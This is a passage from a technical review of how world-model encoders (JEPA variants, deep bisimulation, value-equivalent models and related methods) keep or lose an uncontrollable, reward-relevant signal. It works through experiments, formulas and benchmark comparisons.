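In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear probe recovered up to 2,048 variables with an R² above 0.999. In a harder test with a simulated two-joint arm, R² reached 0.95 when Klindt and colleagues drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem. They then used recordings of a trained controller, in which the joints had persistences of about 1.000 and 0.999 from one frame to the next. The probe recovered the first joint with an R² of 0.71 but failed to recover the second (R² of −0.03).

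That looks like the slower joint crowding out the faster one, but the recordings also violated other assumptions, including the Gaussian one. With frames 16 steps apart, the probe recovered the faster joint better than the slower one (0.87 versus 0.63), so persistence can't fully explain the results. With frames 8 steps apart, it recovered both fairly well, at about 0.8.

The theorem also doesn't cover a latent too small to hold every variable, since its latent has exactly one number for each. When Klindt and colleagues used a smaller latent for a world of eight variables, the encoder kept some of them nearly intact and lost the rest, instead of storing all eight less precisely. They leave open which variables the encoder keeps. When all the variables are equally persistent, the objective doesn't favor any of them, but a robot in front of a paused television sees one feature that is more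 persistent than all the others.

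## An uncontrollable signal that matters

Suppose the lamp that shows the arm which mark to use changes colour at random. An objective based only on predictability or controllability can't distinguish the lamp from static on the television. Removing the static from the latent improves control, but if the lamp's colour is removed too, the arm picks the wrong mark half the time.

### A random bit in the corner of the image

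Pendharkar measured this loss in small artificial worlds. In the main one, each image is 12 by 12 grey pixels. A 3-by-3 patch in one corner shows a bit over a background of stripes that advance in a fixed pattern. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the bit and 0 otherwise.

The bit repeats with probability p, which is 0.5 by default, so an ideal model could predict the background perfectly but could do no better than chance on the bit. In other versions, the agent's action toggles the bit, the reward doesn't depend on it, or both. Together, the versions cover all four combinations of whether the bit is controllable and whether it is relevant to the reward.

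Pendharkar trained the same encoder with six objectives, three times each:

- Reconstruction rebuilds the image.
- Plain JEPA predicts the next latent without the action.
- Action-conditioned JEPA also gives the predictor the action.
- Controllability-based JEPA adds a network that guesses the action.
- Inverse dynamics also guesses the action, and tests how much the choice of recorded actions matters.
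- Reward-grounded JEPA adds a loss based on reward labels.

The table shows how accurately a linear probe read the bit from the latent; guessing scores 0.50. For the inverse-dynamics row, the recorded agent usually chose the action with the higher reward.

| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
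| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Action-conditioned JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Controllability-based JEPA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, informed actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Reward-grounded JEPA | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Reconstruction keeps the bit in every case because it is visible. The reward-grounded model is the only one that keeps the bit in all the cases where it matters and no others. The predictive models without reward lose the bit when it is uncontrollable but relevant, scoring 0.51 or 0.52 depending on the run. Their latents have an effective rank between 38 and 42, so they haven't collapsed.

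Inverse dynamics keeps the bit only because the recorded agent responded to it. When the actions were random, its score fell to 0.52. Keeping the bit is useful here, but an encoder can store the television in the same way if the operator glances at it.

The first two columns complicate Pendharkar's explanation that latent prediction loses the bit because the bit is unpredictable. When the action toggles the bit, a predictor that receives the action could forecast the bit perfectly, yet action-conditioned JEPA scored 0.51 there too. These results contradict Pendharkar's description of the controllable, relevant bit as a trivial case that every objective keeps. The model probably learned the background instead because the background was easier to learn, as happened with fixed backgrounds.

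Results at different values of p give some support to Pendharkar's explanation. In a second world with 32 by 32 pixel images, JEPA's accuracy rose from 0.61 at p = 0.5 to 1.00 at p = 1, while reconstruction's stayed at 1.00. But if the bit never changes in the test data either, a probe can score perfectly at p = 1 without using the latent.

### A larger latent or a few reward labels

Enlarging the latent hardly helped JEPA here, whereas in the linear systems a larger latent would have had room for both the signal and the distractor. When Pendharkar increased the latent from 16 numbers to 1,024, seven times the number of pixels in the image, JEPA's accuracy rose only from 0.51 to 0.56. The encoder can fill the extra coordinates with different functions of the striped background, all of which are perfectly predictable. The reward-grounded model scored 1.00 at every size up to 512 and 0.91 at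 1,024, a drop that Pendharkar attributes to too little training.

The reward-grounded model also needed few labels. Its accuracy was 0.72 when 1% of the 20,000 training transitions had reward labels, 0.77 at 2% (400 labels) and 1.00 at 5% (1,000 labels). Pendharkar counts 2% as sufficient because accuracy passes the threshold of 0.75, but 5% is the smallest share that recovered the bit fully.

The reward is 1 if the action matches the bit and 0 if it doesn't, so the action and reward together reveal the bit. Few real tasks have rewards this informative.

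A third world, with a marker for the agent and a drifting texture, gave much the same result. Plain JEPA scored 0.51 and the reward-grounded model scored 1.00. Action-conditioned JEPA reached 0.61 and inverse dynamics 0.60, with large differences between runs. Pendharkar suggests that the random actions happened to carry information about the bit in some runs. But with 20,000 transitions, a chance correlation would typically be below 1%, so chance seems unlikely to be the full explanation.

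These worlds are all tiny and synthetic, and Pendharkar did not test a large pretrained model or a robot. The study shows that the loss can happen, but not how often it does in natural video. It also does not settle what happens when the lamp helps to predict something else in the image. Predictive closure could then favour keeping it.

### Bisimulation distance

The remedies that use reward need a way to decide which differences between images matter. Bisimulation is a strict one: two states count as equivalent if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to equivalent next states with the same probabilities. The bisimulation distance turns this into a matter of degree:

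d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ W(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a)) ]

Here R is the reward, P gives the probabilities of the next states, and γ is a discount factor below 1. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. W uses d itself to measure how far the probability moves, so the definition is recursive.

Take two states that differ only in the lamp. Moving the block to the left mark earns 1 under one colour and 0 under the other, and for the right mark it is the other way round, so the reward difference is 1 for either action. If the lamp keeps its colour with probability p, the two forecasts of its next colour differ by |2p − 1| of the probability, which has to move a distance d. Therefore

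d = 1 + γ|2p − 1|d, so d = 1/(1 − γ|2p − 1|)

For a lamp that changes at random, p = 0.5 and the distance is 1. With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, the distance is about 3.6. If two states differ only in whether the television is bright or dark, their reward difference is 0, so the equation becomes d = γ|2p − 1|d. The only solution is d = 0, whether the screen shows static or a paused picture. Bisimulation therefore distinguishes the lamp's states but not the television's, at every level of persistence.

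### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train an encoder so that distances between latents match this kind of distance. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), works on pairs of recorded steps i and j:

1. It encodes both images as zᵢ and zⱼ.
2. A dynamics model predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next latent for each.
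3. Training minimises

J = ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γW₂(P̂ᵢ, P̂ⱼ) )²

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the recorded rewards and P̂ᵢ and P̂ⱼ are the two predictions. W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that has a simple formula for Gaussians.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that merging states that are close together does limited damage to a controller. If γ = 0.9 and the weight on future differences is also 0.9, merging states within a distance of 0.01 changes the best achievable value by at most 2, when the maximum is 10. (This uses a version of the distance that can't exceed 1.)

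In tests on simulated robots with plain backgrounds, a model trained by reconstruction generally did best. With natural videos in the background, DBC did substantially better than the methods based on reconstruction or contrastive losses. A DBC encoder trained with bouncing circles in the background also worked when videos replaced the circles.

In a simulated driving task with realistic traffic, clouds and shadows, DBC drove an average of 179 metres. An agent that learned directly from the images drove 123 metres, and DeepMDP, which trains its latent to predict the reward and the next latent, drove 107. But DBC's crashes were more violent than DeepMDP's, and each method had only three training runs.

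### When both colours earn the same reward

The loss J leaves out the maximum over actions, which is hard to compute from images. It compares the rewards for the actions the agent took, and this can remove the lamp's colour from the latent. Once the arm always chooses the correct mark, it earns 1 under both colours. The reward difference is then 0, and so is the future difference if the lamp is random, so training on J moves the latents for the two colours together. Random actions don't help either, because the rewards in a pair then differ half the time whether or not the lamp's colour is the same.

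Zhang and colleagues argue that states close together in this distance are more likely to have the same best action. The two lamp states are a counterexample, since they are equally valuable but need opposite actions. DBC may still encode the lamp's colour, because its encoder also learns from estimates of each action's value, which depend on the colour. Pendharkar calculates a distance of 1 for the random bit and calls it "on-policy", which normally means averaged over the agent's own actions, but 1 is the distance for one fixed action.

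Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, examined whether the distance loss is what makes such methods work. They compared five of them, including DBC, across 370 combinations of task and noise. DeepMDP and a standard agent with no special representation loss were strong baselines. Training an encoder with only the distance loss made little difference to how well the latent filtered out noise. The method that did best on noisy lists of numbers owed much of its success to latent prediction and to normalising the latents. They also found that grey background videos, the usual test, add little difficulty, whereas random noise on every pixel is hard.

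### Bisimulation without the reward

Most recordings don't include rewards, so a method that works without them is appealing. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) drop the reward in *JEPA-Bisim*, which builds on frozen image features. They argue that the difference in dynamics is enough to identify equivalent states, and that using rewards would tie the model to one task.

But without the reward difference, the distance between the two lamp states is 0 for every p, just as for the television. This holds for every pair of states. If D is the largest distance between any two states, the equation gives D ≤ γD, and since γ < 1, D must be 0. The exact distance therefore doesn't separate any states, so Toso and colleagues need a variance penalty to prevent collapse.

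Their model is nonetheless robust. In a maze task, changing the background lowered the success rate of DINO-WM, a world model that uses the same kind of frozen features, by an average of 21.5%, while their model's success rate rose by 3.1%. On a block-pushing task with little training data, DINO-WM's success rate fell by an average of 47.6% and their model's by 7.8%, although their model started from a lower success rate (0.36 versus 0.48).

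The gain may come more from the variance penalty than from bisimulation. The backgrounds changed only at test time, so the bisimulation loss had no pairs of training images with different backgrounds to compare. Toso and colleagues designed the variance penalty to avoid preserving the direction in which the frozen features mostly record the background.

### Adding bisimulation to Dreamer

The hybrid model in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* removes DreamerV3's decoder and combines bisimulation with masking:

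1. It hides half of each video in blocks of 10 by 10 pixels that last four frames.
2. One branch encodes the masked video, and a slowly updated copy encodes the original. Both use the same memory.
3. One loss brings the two latents for the same moment together.
4. A bisimulation loss compares latents from different moments, using their rewards and predicted next latents.
5. The masked branch must also predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

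The model did well on two robot-arm tasks set against realistic home interiors that changed between episodes. It scored 278 on turning a tap, compared with 138 for DreamerV3, 71 for a Denoised MDP and 47 for TIA. On lifting a cube, it scored 284 and TIA scored 274. That difference is too small to rank one above the other, though TIA's results varied about twice as much.

Bisimulation worked poorly without masking. When the researchers added only the bisimulation loss to DreamerV3's architecture, the resulting model was often the worst of the versions they compared, and it failed almost completely on one arm-reaching task. They think this happened because bisimulation relies on predicted next latents, and noise makes those predictions inaccurate. Masking alone did about as well as the full model on nearly half the tasks.

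Masking can make the model lose small, unpredictable cues. If a block covers the lamp for four frames, the masked branch can't infer its randomly changing colour from the surrounding frames. The loss that matches the two branches then favours leaving the lamp out, while the reward loss favours keeping it. The researchers saw a possible example on the pole task, where bisimulation alone beat the full model, perhaps because the masks sometimes hid the pole.

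### Models that only need the right values

A planner doesn't need latent distances to mean anything if the model gives it correct rewards and values. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, builds a definition on this idea. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, the Bellman update is

(T_π v)(s) = E[R(s, a) + γv(s′)]

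where a is the policy's action and s′ is the next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them. Grimm argues that a model with limited capacity should spend it on getting these updates right. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that classical model learning ignores how the agent will use the model, so it may represent irrelevant parts of the environment.

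Whether the model has to represent the lamp depends on the chosen set of policies. Suppose v is 0 everywhere. The policy "always use the left mark" has an update of 1 under one colour and 0 under the other, so the model has to represent the lamp. If the set contains only the random policy, the update is 0.5 under both colours, and a model without the lamp is equivalent. The chosen set of functions matters too. If it included a function that depends on the television's brightness, the model would have to predict that brightness.

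Grimm counts MuZero among the successes that this principle explains. MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned Go, chess and Atari games, has no decoder and trains its latent to predict rewards, values and good moves along sequences of actions. Predicting which mark the arm should choose requires knowing the lamp's colour, even though both colours lead to the same value.

### Too little reward, or the wrong one

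Rare rewards are a problem for these methods too. While every recorded reward is zero, DBC can reduce its loss to zero by giving every image the same latent. Most of the methods that Luo and colleagues compared also use latent prediction, which trains the encoder before the first success but doesn't favour encoding a lamp that changes at random. If the robot can't find a reward without using the lamp, the encoder may discard the lamp's state before any reward shows that it matters.

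A latent fitted to one reward may also be useless for the next task. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, their latent contains everything that affects the original reward, now or later, so it should transfer to a new reward that depends on some of the same things. In their tests, a robot could learn to stand or run using a frozen encoder trained for walking. They warn that the same encoder wouldn't work for picking up objects, because objects don't affect walking and the encoder would leave them out.

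### Relevance from behaviour or a request

Recordings of competent behaviour contain some information about what matters, even without rewards. Hu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *SWIM*, use them to weight the variables that a simulator records, such as positions and joint angles. A network learns to predict the recorded action from

qₜ and g ⊙ (qₜ₊ₕ − qₜ)

where qₜ is the list of variables now, qₜ₊ₕ is the list h steps later, and g contains a weight between 0 and 1 for each variable. A penalty lowers the weights of variables whose changes don't help. The world model then trains its latents so that the distances between them correlate with the weighted distances between the simulator's variables.

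On five robot-arm tasks, this improved planning success by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points over equal weights, using the best penalty for each task. With a single default setting, the average gain was about one point. Hu and colleagues also added 26 unrelated variables to the 22 real ones, and no added variable received a weight above 0.31. With equal weights, success fell from 75.5% to 74.2% after the addition. With learned weights, it was 75.2%, but this test used a single training run.

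SWIM would probably give the lamp a low weight. A demonstrator responds to the lamp's current colour, which the network already receives through qₜ, and the change to the next random colour carries no information about the action. SWIM's weights therefore measure which changes accompany actions. The informed inverse-dynamics model in Pendharkar's experiment kept the bit because it had to read the bit's current value from the latent.

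The model in *World Models with Configurable Perception* instead takes a written query that identifies the target. Its encoder trains on pairs of cluttered and clean images, learning to predict the clean image's features from the cluttered image and the query. The dynamics model uses only these predicted features. With eight moving distractors that resembled the target, the model kept 83.8% of its success rate on clean images, while the other models kept 42.0%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the other models had no description of the target.

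A query can change with the task, so the same image can produce different latents. When the researchers changed only the colour named in the query, a decoder drew a different block from the same image. But the model also depends on the query being correct. When the query named the wrong object, average success fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% of random actions. The encoder also learns to leave out the lamp if whoever prepares the clean training images removes it as clutter.
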